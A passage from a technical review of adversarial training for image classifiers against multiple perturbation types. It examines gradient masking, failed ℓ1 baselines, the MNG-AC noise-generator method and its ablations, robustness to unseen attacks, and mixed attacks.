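An attack without gradients has less information than one with them, so it should normally do worse. It does worse against the models trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 but far better against the ℓ∞ model, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. The two multi-attack models show the same pattern more weakly, most clearly under ℓ2. No single gradient-based attack brought the MAX model's accuracy below 70%, but union accuracy over all attacks, with and without gradients, was 52.4% for MAX and 49.9% for AVG.

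Adversarial training can encourage gradient masking. The ℓ∞ model withstood ℓ2 PGD on 78.1% of images, more than the model trained on ℓ2. A network trained on all three norms can therefore lower its loss under ℓ2 PGD by learning thresholds, without becoming much harder to fool. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that don't use gradients, or extending methods that mathematically guarantee robustness, but both require a lot of computation.

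They saw no such reversal on CIFAR-10, where the MAX model's accuracy was 83.4% under the Pointwise Attack and 63.1% under SLIDE. Masking can still occur on photographs in other ways.

### Why ordinary ℓ1 training can fail

Training on ℓ1 attacks alone has been unusually difficult. When Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model this way with PGD, it had less than 8% robust accuracy at a budget of 12.

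Croce and Hein trained a network on ten-step SLIDE and regularly tested it during training with both SLIDE and 100 steps of ℓ1-APGD. At first it resisted both. After about 4,000 training steps, its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD dropped to nearly zero while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, because the network has learned to resist only the examples that the training attack produces.

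The cause is uncertain, but Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE always changes a similar number of values, so training never covers much of the ℓ1 ball. Two other results fit this explanation. Making SLIDE change 5% of the values at each step instead of 1% prevented the collapse, though the final accuracy was only about 50%. Tramèr and Boneh had also found that changing a fixed share of the values led to overfitting, and they avoided it by choosing the share at random between 0.5% and 20% and doubling the attack steps to 20.

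Training on ten steps of ℓ1-APGD did not collapse. The model kept 59.7% accuracy under the worst of five other attacks and 60.3% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack lowered accuracy more than the other five on most models, so this small reversal may mean the model had adapted slightly to the attack it trained on.

### Warning signs in a published table

The comparison that Madaan and colleagues published for MNG-AC includes a CIFAR-10 baseline trained only on ℓ1. Its scores look wrong in three ways:

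- It has 93.9% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD, above its clean accuracy of 93.3%. A working attack can always leave an image unchanged, so it should never raise accuracy. The difference is small enough to be noise, but the attack clearly achieved nothing.
- Its accuracy falls to 80.7% under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white and uses no gradients. A crude attack has beaten one that should be much stronger.
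- It has 0.0% accuracy under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. When ℓ1 training works, it gives substantial robustness to both, as the earlier comparison of single-attack models showed.

Gradient masking would explain all three. This is inferred from the scores, but the known collapse of ordinary ℓ1 training makes it likely. The ℓ1 baseline for SVHN follows the same pattern, with 77.2% under ℓ1 attacks and 0.0% under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The Tiny-ImageNet baseline departs from it, with 44.6% under ℓ1, 41.9% under ℓ2 and 10.5% under ℓ∞, so the training method seems to fail only on some datasets.

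A faulty baseline distorts the measured trade-off between attacks. Taken at face value, the CIFAR-10 results imply that robustness to ℓ1 attacks eliminates robustness to the other attacks. They also put MNG-AC's accuracy under ℓ1 attacks at 65.4%, 15 points below the 80.7% of a model trained only against ℓ1 attacks. Croce and Hein tested at a nearly identical budget of 8 and found a gap of 10 points, with 60.6% for the MNG-AC model and 70.6% for their own ℓ1-trained model, even though theirs was the smaller network.

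The baseline also makes multi-attack training look better than it is on average robust accuracy. The baseline averages 26.8% over the three norms, about half of what Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained models reached. A fair test needs working baselines and the same strong attacks for every model, so the next section relies on a retrained version of MNG-AC.

Madaan and colleagues tested ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robustness with AutoAttack, among other attacks, but did not use its ℓ1 version. They tested ℓ1 robustness with SLIDE, salt-and-pepper noise and EAD, an older attack that searches for sparse changes. Their ℓ1 scores are therefore the most likely to be too high.

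### Attack ensembles that measure the whole curve

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image. If the smallest ℓ1 change found for an image is 9.3, the image counts as robust at a budget of 8 but not at 12. One run therefore gives the robust accuracy at every budget.

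They started with seven attack algorithms, some with restarts and versions that aim for particular wrong classes. A greedy procedure built an ensemble for each norm by repeatedly adding an attack or extending the run, whichever gave the most improvement per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each.

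To score an attack, they compared its curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget with the lowest curve that the whole pool of attacks could produce. Suppose a model has perfect clean accuracy and the pool reduces its robust accuracy to zero at a budget of 10. Perfect accuracy over that whole range would give an area of 10 under the curve. If the pool's curve has an area of 4 beneath it, the pool has removed 6. A single attack that leaves 4.3 has removed 5.7, so it scores 5.7/6, or 95%.

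With 12,000 queries per image, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. The margins were small. Under ℓ1, the ensemble scored 98.9% on average and AutoAttack 97.8%. On the MSD model of Maini and colleagues, one of the 17 used to build the ensembles, the ensemble scored 99.1% and AutoAttack 97.6%.

Holding out 13 models strengthens the design, and performance on them was almost the same as on the other 17. But the comparison favours the ensembles in two ways. The reference curve comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, and AutoAttack's curve is approximated by straight lines between measurements at ten budgets. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

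The pool also contains only gradient-based attacks. That matters little for models with ordinary adversarial training, but a model like the MNIST one could make every attack in the pool fail without being robust. Someone evaluating a new defence should add Square Attack or a decision-based attack.

### An audit of ten public models

*Auto-ART*, from April 2026, is a software framework that combines attacks under several norms with quick checks for gradient masking. The 23.5-point average drop from ℓ∞ accuracy to worst-norm accuracy, mentioned earlier, comes from its audit of ten ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models. (The paper's abstract describes this as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2 points.)

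The real drop is probably much larger. The ten models average about 64% under ℓ∞, so the measured drop would leave them at about 40% under the worst norm. The audit's only ℓ1 attack was EAD, with budgets of up to 10. In Croce and Hein's tests, EAD reduced one ℓ∞-trained model's accuracy to 26.2% at a budget of 12, while AutoAttack reduced it to 8.3%. One of the ten audited models also appears to be the WideResNet-70-16 that scored more than 57 points lower under ℓ1 than under ℓ∞ in Croce and Hein's later experiments.

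The check for gradient masking is also doubtful. It flags a model if the average length of the loss gradient exceeds 0.1, but masking in the MNIST case came from gradients of zero, which this rule would not flag. The two models it flagged were the two least robust of the ten. Its reported detection rate of 92% comes from the same 12 known cases used to choose the threshold, so it is little evidence of how well the check works on new models. The framework can also test for masking more directly, by comparing attacks that use gradients with attacks that do not.

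### A checklist for a claimed result

- **ℓ1 attack:** Look for ℓ1-APGD or another attack with the exact projection, and check the budget.
- **Attacks without gradients:** There should be at least one. If it beats the gradient-based attacks, suspect masking.
- **Clean accuracy:** No score under attack should be higher.
- **Larger budgets:** Accuracy should fall to about zero as the budget grows, since an attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class.
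- **More effort:** Extra steps and restarts should barely lower the score.
- **Different attacks:** The tests should include some that the model did not train on.
- **Baselines:** Single-attack models should transfer between norms about as well as in other studies. An ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 model with no robustness to ℓ2 has probably failed to train properly.
- **Sample size:** With 1,000 test images, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a lead of one point means little unless it recurs across runs or datasets.

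## Whether the noise generator earns its cost

MNG-AC extends SAT with a consistency loss and a generator that makes one of the three images the loss compares. Random noise could supply that image with almost no computation, so the generator is worth using only if learned noise produces a more robust classifier than random noise does. Most published comparisons test the whole method against methods that have neither part, so they provide little evidence about the generator alone.

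### The original comparison

Madaan and colleagues trained each method three times on each dataset and averaged the results, with an ℓ1 budget of about 7.8.

| Dataset and method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AVG | 86.0% | 34.1% | 65.7% | 61.3% | 34.1% | 53.7% | 16.9 |
| CIFAR-10, MAX | 84.2% | 39.9% | 64.5% | 57.9% | 39.7% | 54.1% | 16.3 |
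| CIFAR-10, MSD | 82.7% | 43.5% | 63.1% | 54.3% | 42.7% | 53.6% | 16.7 |
| CIFAR-10, MNG-AC | 81.7% | 41.4% | 65.2% | 65.4% | 41.4% | 57.2% | 8.4 |
| SVHN, AVG | 91.6% | 21.5% | 56.1% | 61.2% | 20.4% | 45.9% | 24.1 |
| SVHN, MAX | 86.9% | 28.8% | 56.3% | 48.9% | 28.8% | 44.7% | 22.7 |
| SVHN, MSD | 81.8% | 34.1% | 54.1% | 43.4% | 34.1% | 44.0% | 23.7 |
| SVHN, MNG-AC | 92.6% | 34.2% | 66.7% | 71.3% | 34.2% | 57.4% | 11.9 |
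| Tiny-ImageNet, AVG | 56.0% | 23.7% | 44.6% | 43.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% | 26.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MAX | 53.5% | 29.8% | 42.4% | 39.5% | 29.8% | 37.3% | 24.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MSD | 53.0% | 29.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 25.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MNG-AC | 53.1% | 28.1% | 44.4% | 45.1% | 28.1% | 39.1% | 13.2 |

MNG-AC has the highest average robust accuracy on all three datasets and takes about half as long to train as the other methods. But its union accuracy is 1.3 points behind MSD on CIFAR-10, level with MSD on SVHN and 1.7 points behind MAX on Tiny-ImageNet.

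On CIFAR-10, training with the noise generator gives higher average accuracy than MAX, mostly because of its results against ℓ1 attacks. It gains 7.5 points under ℓ1, 1.5 under ℓ∞ and 0.7 under ℓ2. The ℓ1 gain is the least certain of the three because the tests did not include ℓ1-APGD.

On SVHN, MNG-AC beats AVG by 10 to 13 points under every norm, a gap that is harder to explain by a weak attack. The other two baselines on that dataset may be poor, though. Both were trained at a reduced learning rate, about a twentieth of MNG-AC's, and the MSD model classified only 81.8% of clean images correctly. It may not have finished learning in 30 epochs.

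On SVHN, a model trained only on ℓ2 attacks reached 62.9% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, while MNG-AC reached 66.7%. Madaan and colleagues take this as a sign that MNG-AC uses what it learns from one attack to defend against another. The gap may also mean that the ℓ2-only model could be improved, for instance by giving it a consistency loss too.

The paper's main claim for CIFAR-10 is that union accuracy improves by about 31% and average accuracy by 24%, in relative terms, over the best single-attack training. Both percentages are measured against an ℓ∞-trained model with 31.5% union and 46.3% average accuracy. But the ℓ2-trained model had a higher average accuracy, 49.6%, and the relative improvement over that is 15%.

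Some figures differ between the main tables and the appendix. MNG-AC's clean accuracy is given as both 81.7% and 84.9% on CIFAR-10, and as both 92.6% and 93.4% on SVHN. The lower CIFAR-10 figure is probably right, since the ablation repeats it and Croce and Hein got 81.3% when they ran the same code. For AVG on Tiny-ImageNet under ℓ2 attacks, the main table lists 46.6% and the appendix 44.6%, but only the appendix figure is consistent with the stated average.

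### Learned noise against random noise

The saving in training time comes from SAT, which runs one attack per batch instead of three. On CIFAR-10, SAT alone took 5.5 hours, and adding both the consistency loss and the generator made training about 50% longer. Madaan and colleagues separated the effects of these two parts in an ablation, leaving out one component at a time. In the middle run for each dataset, plain Gaussian noise replaces the generator's output.

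| Dataset and method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SAT | 86.6% | 35.1% | 66.9% | 61.8% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, SAT + consistency, random noise | 80.3% | 40.6% | 63.5% | 62.0% | 40.6% | 55.4% | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10, MNG-AC | 81.7% | 41.4% | 65.2% | 65.4% | 41.4% | 57.2% | 8.4 |
| SVHN, SAT | 92.3% | 26.2% | 63.2% | 64.4% | 26.2% | 51.0% | 7.6 |
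| SVHN, SAT + consistency, random noise | 92.2% | 31.4% | 63.9% | 65.2% | 31.1% | 53.5% | 8.7 |
| SVHN, MNG-AC | 92.6% | 34.2% | 66.7% | 71.3% | 34.2% | 57.4% | 11.9 |

On CIFAR-10, MNG-AC's union accuracy is 6.4 points higher than SAT's. The consistency loss with random noise provides 5.6 of those points, and learning the noise adds 0.8. For average accuracy, learning the noise contributes more than the consistency loss, 1.8 points compared with 0.8. The generator helps more on SVHN, where it adds 3.1 points of union accuracy and 3.9 of average accuracy. Compared with random noise, it lengthens training by 24% on CIFAR-10 and 37% on SVHN.

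The 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. Accuracy under ℓ∞ is practically the same as union accuracy here, and its standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 0.8 points. With three runs of each kind, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.6 points. But the union gain on SVHN is about three standard errors, and the gains in average accuracy are even larger relative to their variation. So the learned noise very likely had an effect in these experiments, at least against the attacks tested.

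Learning the noise helped most against ℓ1 attacks, adding 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on SVHN. It helped least against the ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, which determines the union score there. The consistency loss with random noise lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.3 points, and learning the noise recovered 1.4 of them. On SVHN, neither the consistency loss nor the learned noise had much effect on clean accuracy.

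The size of the noise probably doesn't explain the difference. The random noise had a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If it went through the same projection as the generator's output, more than 97% of the values would have reached the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Random noise would then be about as large as the limit allows, and learned noise could do better only through its pattern.

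The ablation does not include a run with the consistency loss on only the clean and attacked images, so we cannot tell how much of the 5.6 points depends on having a noisy image at all.

### Adding unlabelled images

Madaan and colleagues also combined MNG-AC with robust self-training, a semi-supervised method. An ordinary classifier labels a large set of unlabelled images, and the robust model then trains on these and the original data. For CIFAR-10, the unlabelled set usually has 500,000 images, ten times as many as the training set.

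| Dataset and method | Clean | Union | Average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training with extra images | 88.9% | 35.7% | 50.1% | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10, MNG-AC | 81.7% | 41.4% | 57.2% | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, MNG-AC with extra images | 88.7% | 47.2% | 64.9% | 78.5 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ training with extra images | 95.6% | 3.5% | 31.1% | 81.0 |
| SVHN, MNG-AC | 92.6% | 34.2% | 57.4% | 11.9 |
| SVHN, MNG-AC with extra images | 96.3% | 43.8% | 65.1% | 85.0 |

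The extra images add 5.8 points of union accuracy on CIFAR-10, about seven times what the generator adds, and they raise clean accuracy by 7 points. They also make training more than nine times as long. Per extra hour of training, the extra images add 0.08 points of union accuracy, the generator adds 0.5, and the consistency loss with random noise adds 4.3. A developer with a fixed amount of computation should therefore start with the consistency loss. The extra images make sense for someone who can train for days and wants the best model, particularly if clean accuracy matters.

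These runs provide no further evidence about the generator, because the only other method trained on the extra images was ℓ∞ training. SAT with a consistency loss and random noise might have done nearly as well if trained on the same images.

### An independent retraining

Croce and Hein retrained MNG-AC on CIFAR-10 with its original code, raising the ℓ1 budget to 12 and scaling the ℓ1 step size to match. They tested the result with the stronger APGD attacks. The figures for the other methods come from the earlier comparison of the five rules, which used Croce and Hein's own code but the same network and number of epochs.

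| Method | Union, Madaan and colleagues | Union, Croce and Hein | Change (points) | Average, Croce and Hein | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 35.0% | 45.7% | +10.7 | 56.2% | 925 |
| AVG | 34.1% | 45.1% | +11.0 | 56.1% | 2,771 |
| MAX | 39.7% | 47.4% | +7.7 | 54.6% | 2,479 |
| MSD | 42.7% | 46.9% | +4.2 | 55.1% | 1,554 |
| E-AT | not tested | 46.4% | – | 56.3% | 921 |
| MNG-AC | 41.4% | 43.3% | +1.9 | 56.0% | 1,500 |

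MNG-AC now has the lowest union accuracy of the six methods. SAT, the method it extends, scores 2.4 points higher, and MNG-AC takes 62% longer per epoch than SAT. MNG-AC also no longer leads in average accuracy. MSD took twice as long as MNG-AC in the original experiments but takes only 4% longer here.

It still leads only under ℓ1 attacks, with 57.6% accuracy against 56.0% for E-AT, the next best of the six. The ℓ1 gain in the original results therefore did not come only from weak attacks. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks lowers its union score, at 43.5% against 45.4% to 48.4% for the others.

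The comparison between SAT and MNG-AC is not like for like. Croce and Hein trained SAT with APGD, while the MNG-AC code uses older attacks. They also gave SAT, and every other method in the table except MNG-AC, a different loss. It is a version of TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019:

**TRADES loss = cross-entropy on the clean image + a weight × KL(prediction on the clean image, prediction on the attacked image)**

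AVG had only one of these two advantages, the TRADES loss. It used the older training attacks and still finished 1.8 points ahead of MNG-AC. Since AVG and SAT optimise the same objective and scored almost the same, the better training attacks probably explain little of SAT's lead over MNG-AC. The loss is a more likely cause, along with settings such as the learning rate, whose maximum was 0.1 for the other methods and 0.21 in the original MNG-AC experiments.

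The second term of TRADES is itself a consistency loss that compares the clean image with the attacked one and involves no noise, so this SAT is close to the run that the ablation left out. When Madaan and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ attacks alone, TRADES raised ℓ∞ accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.9% to 48.9% and union accuracy from 25.6% to 31.5%, but it lowered both on Tiny-ImageNet.

Much of MNG-AC's original lead over SAT thus seems to come from a consistency loss, which a developer can use without a second network. The retraining did not test whether a generator would improve this stronger version of SAT. Until someone tests that, SAT with APGD and a TRADES-type loss is the better starting point. The generator is still worth trying if the main aim is average accuracy or resistance to ℓ1 attacks, or if the images resemble those in SVHN, where it helped most.

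### The authors' reply

Before this retraining, Croce and Hein had shown that their ℓ1-trained model was more robust to ℓ1 attacks than MNG-AC. Madaan and colleagues replied that the comparison was unfair because MNG-AC is not designed for ℓ1 robustness alone and loses some of it in the trade-off between attack types.

The reply is a reasonable answer to that comparison. Every multi-attack method in the retraining has lower ℓ1 accuracy than the ℓ1 specialist, and MNG-AC comes closest, 4.0 points behind. But the reply doesn't address the weakness of the ℓ1 attacks in the original tests. A trade-off between attacks also can't explain the later union results, because SAT, MAX and the other multi-attack methods face the same trade-off.

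### Later papers that use MNG-AC

The comparison in *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows the original pattern again. It used a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and a ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dataset | Union: MNG-AC, MSD | Average: MNG-AC, best of AVG, MAX and MSD | Clean: MNG-AC, MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3%, 42.2% | 55.5%, 52.8% | 77.9%, 79.1% |
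| SVHN | 32.9%, 33.6% | 54.6%, 46.2% | 86.6%, 83.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 27.6%, 28.0% | 37.8%, 36.3% | 50.4%, 51.3% |

MNG-AC again has the best average accuracy of the four rules. Its union accuracy is slightly lower than MSD's, but the gaps are too small to rank the two. On CIFAR-10, the MSD model's listed score against the worst attack is 0.2 points higher than its ℓ∞ accuracy, although a true union accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy against any single attack.

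The ℓ1 scores may be unreliable here as well. The CIFAR-10 model that Gong and colleagues trained on ℓ1 alone has 78.1% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks but only 0.6% under ℓ∞ and 1.5% under ℓ2. The MNG-AC paper shows the same sign of failed ℓ1 training. Gong and colleagues' comparison also omits SAT and has no run with random noise, so it supports MNG-AC as a whole but does not isolate the generator's effect.

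The generator has about 5,000 weights, compared with 23.5 million in the ResNet-50, so nearly all the computation it adds comes from the extra passes through the classifier.

On Tiny-ImageNet, training on ℓ∞ attacks alone matches MNG-AC on union accuracy. Gong and colleagues measured 27.5% for the ℓ∞-trained model and 27.6% for MNG-AC. The original experiments gave 29.4% and 28.1%, and training took 4.3 hours for ℓ∞ and 13.2 for MNG-AC. The appendix of the MNG-AC paper lists 19.8% for the ℓ∞-trained model, but the results of Gong and colleagues make 29.4% more plausible. At these budgets ℓ∞ is by far the hardest attack, so a multi-attack method can add little union accuracy.

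Two other groups used SAT as a baseline without the generator. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, compared their method with MAX, AVG, MSD and SAT. They found that robust accuracy under MAX and MSD fluctuated from one epoch to the next, which is another reason to distrust a one-point lead at the end of training.

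The other group is Jiang and Singh, whose RAMP penalty uses no noise. Choosing its weight involves much the same compromise as choosing MNG-AC's. When they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, raising the weight from 2 to 5 increased union accuracy from 44.0% to 44.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 81.2%. SAT is also much easier to implement than the full method, so neither group's choice of baseline is evidence against learned noise.

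### The missing experiment

A proper test would compare learned noise with random noise under strong attacks, keeping the training runs otherwise identical. Four runs would separate the possible sources of a gain.

| Images in the consistency loss | What a gain over the row above would mean |
|---|---|
| Clean and attacked | – |
| Clean, attacked, and random noise within the same budget | A noisy image helps |
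| Clean, attacked, and noise from a generator with fixed random weights | Noise that depends on the image helps |
| Clean, attacked, and noise from a trained generator | Learning the noise helps |

All four runs need the same training attacks, preferably APGD, and the same classification loss, learning rate and number of epochs. Another run with random noise should get as much training time as the run with the generator, which on CIFAR-10 means about 37 epochs instead of 30. Testing should use AutoAttack for all three norms on the full test set.

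Three runs each with random noise and with the generator are too few on CIFAR-10. If union accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.8 points requires about 12 runs of each kind. At the speeds Madaan and colleagues report, these 24 runs would occupy their four-GPU machine for about 180 hours. It would be quicker to start with SVHN, where four runs of each kind, taking about 80 hours in total, would probably reveal a true difference of 3 points.

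The code that Madaan and colleagues published lists no command for the run with random noise and no trained model from it, so retesting the original ablation with stronger attacks requires new training. The code change is small. It replaces the generator's output with projected Gaussian noise and skips the temporary classifier and the generator's update.

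## Testing against attacks left out of training

Developers can train a model only on known attack types, but attackers can invent new ones. Kang and colleagues point out, for instance, that online advertisers alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. Testing a model on attack types left out of its training gives some idea of how robust it would be to new ones.

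### Eight unseen attacks on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein ran eight such attacks against WideResNet-28-10 models trained on one norm or several. Three of the attacks can change a pixel completely but reach only part of the image:

- The sparse attack changes up to 18 of the 1,024 pixels.
- The patch attack repaints a square of 5 by 5 pixels anywhere in the image.
- The frame attack repaints the one-pixel border, which has 124 pixels.

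The other five are the fog, snow, Gabor, elastic and JPEG attacks described earlier. Croce and Hein looked for budgets at which the models would score differently on these five, so the scores are better for comparing models than for judging how safe any of them is.

| Attack | Ordinary | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Perceptual | SAT | MAX | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.1% | 7.3% | 13.2% | 40.9% | 23.3% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 39.5% |
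| Patch | 8.1% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 41.3% | 37.9% | 36.7% | 34.6% | 37.7% |
| Frame | 2.6% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 21.1% | 21.7% | 29.3% | 32.7% | 30.5% |
| Fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 44.9% | 35.6% | 53.5% | 33.5% | 34.5% | 34.8% |
| Snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 22.1% | 20.6% | 25.6% | 29.0% | 35.0% | 33.4% |
| Gabor | 35.0% | 52.5% | 43.5% | 41.2% | 41.8% | 49.8% | 53.4% | 50.2% |
| Elastic | 0.2% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 53.3% | 53.5% | 57.0% | 58.5% | 58.6% |
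| JPEG | 0.0% | 5.1% | 14.0% | 25.5% | 13.7% | 37.4% | 33.5% | 38.7% |
| Average | 12.2% | 30.5% | 29.6% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 38.9% | 39.7% | 40.4% |
| Union | 0.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 13.8% | 15.3% | 15.9% |

E-AT and MAX have nearly twice the union accuracy of the best single-norm model. With 1,000 test images, E-AT's lead over ℓ1 training is about five standard errors, so the gain is real. Its 0.6-point lead over MAX could easily be chance. E-AT still classifies only about one image in six correctly when an attacker can choose among the eight attacks.

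E-AT combines most of the strengths of the single-norm models. Training on ℓ1 protects best against the sparse and patch attacks, which resemble ℓ1 changes, and training on ℓ∞ protects best against snow and Gabor noise. Picking the best of the three single-norm models for each attack would give an average of 40.8%. E-AT averages 40.4% with one model and beats all three under the frame and JPEG attacks.

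Fog is the exception, as every model trained on norm-bounded attacks did worse under it than the ordinary network. Fog makes a large, smooth change to the whole picture, unlike anything in the three norm balls.

Union accuracy is also much further below the individual accuracies than it was for the three norms, where the model that classified an image correctly under the ℓ∞ attack nearly always did so under the others too. E-AT's lowest accuracy under any one of these attacks is 30.5%, almost twice its union accuracy, so different attacks succeed on different images. Adding a ninth attack would probably lower union accuracy again.

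Croce and Hein also tested the models on common corruptions, such as blur and noise, which no attacker had optimised. E-AT classified 71.3% of these images correctly, about the same as the ordinary network (71.6%), and ℓ2 training did best with 79.2%. Developers worried only about problems like bad weather or poor cameras therefore have little reason to use multi-attack training.

### Training on perceptual distance

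In 2021, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed perceptual adversarial training, which aims to cover unseen attacks with a single broad attack type. It measures a change with LPIPS, a distance between a neural network's internal activations for the original and altered images. The attacker may make any change that keeps this distance within the budget. If the distance matches human perception well, the attack type includes every change that people would barely notice, whatever its size in pixel values.

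In Croce and Hein's test, the perceptual model had 33.9% average and 8.0% union accuracy, no better overall than ℓ1 training. It had the highest score under fog and did well on common corruptions (76.9%), but was weak against the JPEG, frame and sparse attacks. A repainted patch or border is easy to see, so a limit on perceptual distance may exclude many such changes from training. The comparison is approximate because the perceptual model is a ResNet-50 and the others are WideResNets.

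### MNG-AC on rotations and corruptions

Madaan and colleagues tested their noise-generator method on rotated and shifted images, first without any such images in training and then with them.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | 54.2% | 58.7% |
| MAX | 54.3% | 54.4% |
| MSD | 52.5% | 45.9% |
| MNG-AC | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| MNG-AC, also trained on rotations | 68.9% | 83.0% |

When trained without rotations, MNG-AC is about two points behind MAX on CIFAR-10 and six points ahead of AVG on SVHN. The comparison doesn't include a run with random noise, so the SVHN lead may come from the consistency loss instead of the generator.

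Training on rotations adds 18.0 points on SVHN and 16.5 on CIFAR-10. The paper's text gives relative gains of 26.1% and 36.6%, but its table implies about 31% and 28%. Without rotation training, the four methods are within 2 points of one another on CIFAR-10. Training time on CIFAR-10 also fell from 8.4 to 6.0 hours, probably because a batch of rotations takes less computation than a batch of PGD. Madaan and colleagues report similar robustness to the three norms after adding rotations. A developer who can name a likely attack should therefore train on it rather than rely on robustness transferring from other attacks.

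The scores for models not trained on rotations look too high. In Tramèr and Boneh's exhaustive search, an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model kept only about 9% accuracy. Training on several norms might raise that somewhat, but a jump to over 50% suggests that the search was weaker or the range of rotations was narrower.

Madaan and colleagues also measured error on 15 common corruptions of CIFAR-10. For this test, they added four other corruptions to MNG-AC's training: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

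| Model | Average error | Fog | Low contrast | Average of the other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 training | 16.6% | 17.7% | 27.6% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 training | 18.7% | 34.8% | 45.0% | 15.4% |
| AVG | 21.8% | 38.5% | 49.5% | 18.4% |
| MAX | 23.8% | 39.5% | 53.0% | 20.3% |
| MNG-AC | 16.6% | 18.6% | 27.1% | 15.7% |

MNG-AC's average error is well below that of AVG and MAX, but those models weren't trained on any corruptions. Some of the test corruptions also closely resemble the four that MNG-AC was trained on. Defocus blur is similar to Gaussian blur, and Gaussian noise is similar to speckle noise. MNG-AC's lead over ℓ2 training comes entirely from fog and low contrast.

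The ℓ1-trained model matched MNG-AC's error on corruptions without being trained on any. This baseline had no robustness to ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks and probably failed to train properly, so low error on corruptions doesn't indicate robustness to attacks.

Madaan and colleagues then tested SVHN models against elastic and JPEG attacks. Under elastic warping, MNG-AC had 79.6% accuracy, AVG 77.1% and MAX 60.2%. Under a JPEG attack with an ℓ2 budget, MAX had the highest accuracy, at 87.0%, compared with 81.4% for MNG-AC. MNG-AC's union accuracy over all four attacks in this test was 3.5% higher, in relative terms, than the better baseline's.

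### Attacks that mix types in one image

An attacker can also combine familiar attack types, for example by rotating an image slightly and then adding faint noise. Union accuracy covers only attacks that use one type per image. Tramèr and Boneh studied what they call affine attacks, in which the attacker picks a number β between 0 and 1 and applies two types of change, using a share β of the first type's budget and 1 − β of the second's.

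Their Claim 3 says that mixing two norms gains nothing against a linear classifier. Let A be the most that the first attack can shift the classifier's weighted total with its full budget, and B the most that the second can. Both effects shrink in proportion to the budget, so the mixture can shift the total by at most:

**β × A + (1 − β) × B**

A mixture of the two attacks shifts the total by a weighted average of A and B, the shifts each attack causes alone, so the mixture's shift can never exceed the larger of them. For example, if the classifier gives a wrong answer once the total shifts by 1.0, and A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, each attack fails alone and an even mixture also fails because it shifts the total by only 0.85. The same limit applies to networks that behave linearly throughout both norm balls around an image.

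Rotations and shifts differ because a smaller budget does not always weaken them. Suppose the attacker may move the image by up to 3 pixels, but the most harmful move is only 1 pixel and changes the total by 0.8. A third of the movement budget is then enough for the full 0.8. That leaves two-thirds of the noise budget, which adds 0.6, so the mixture changes the total by 1.4 and succeeds where each attack alone fails.

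Theorem 4 concerns the artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones, and covers linear classifiers that give every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest weight. It proves that if the rotation can move the strong feature to more than two positions, the mixed attack causes a strictly higher error rate than an attacker can cause by choosing either ℓ∞ noise or rotation.

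Tramèr and Boneh then tested networks trained with MAX on each pair of attacks. To mix rotations with noise, their attack draws random rotations and shifts within the reduced range, runs an ℓ∞ attack on each with the rest of the budget, and keeps the worst result.

| Dataset | Attack types | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
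| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing rotations with noise lowers the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by nearly 10 points and the MNIST model's by 21. The true drops may be larger, because the attack uses only a random sample of rotations. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 lowers accuracy by about 3 points. Tramèr and Boneh treat this as no real gain for the attacker, which is consistent with earlier evidence that networks are close to linear near the data.

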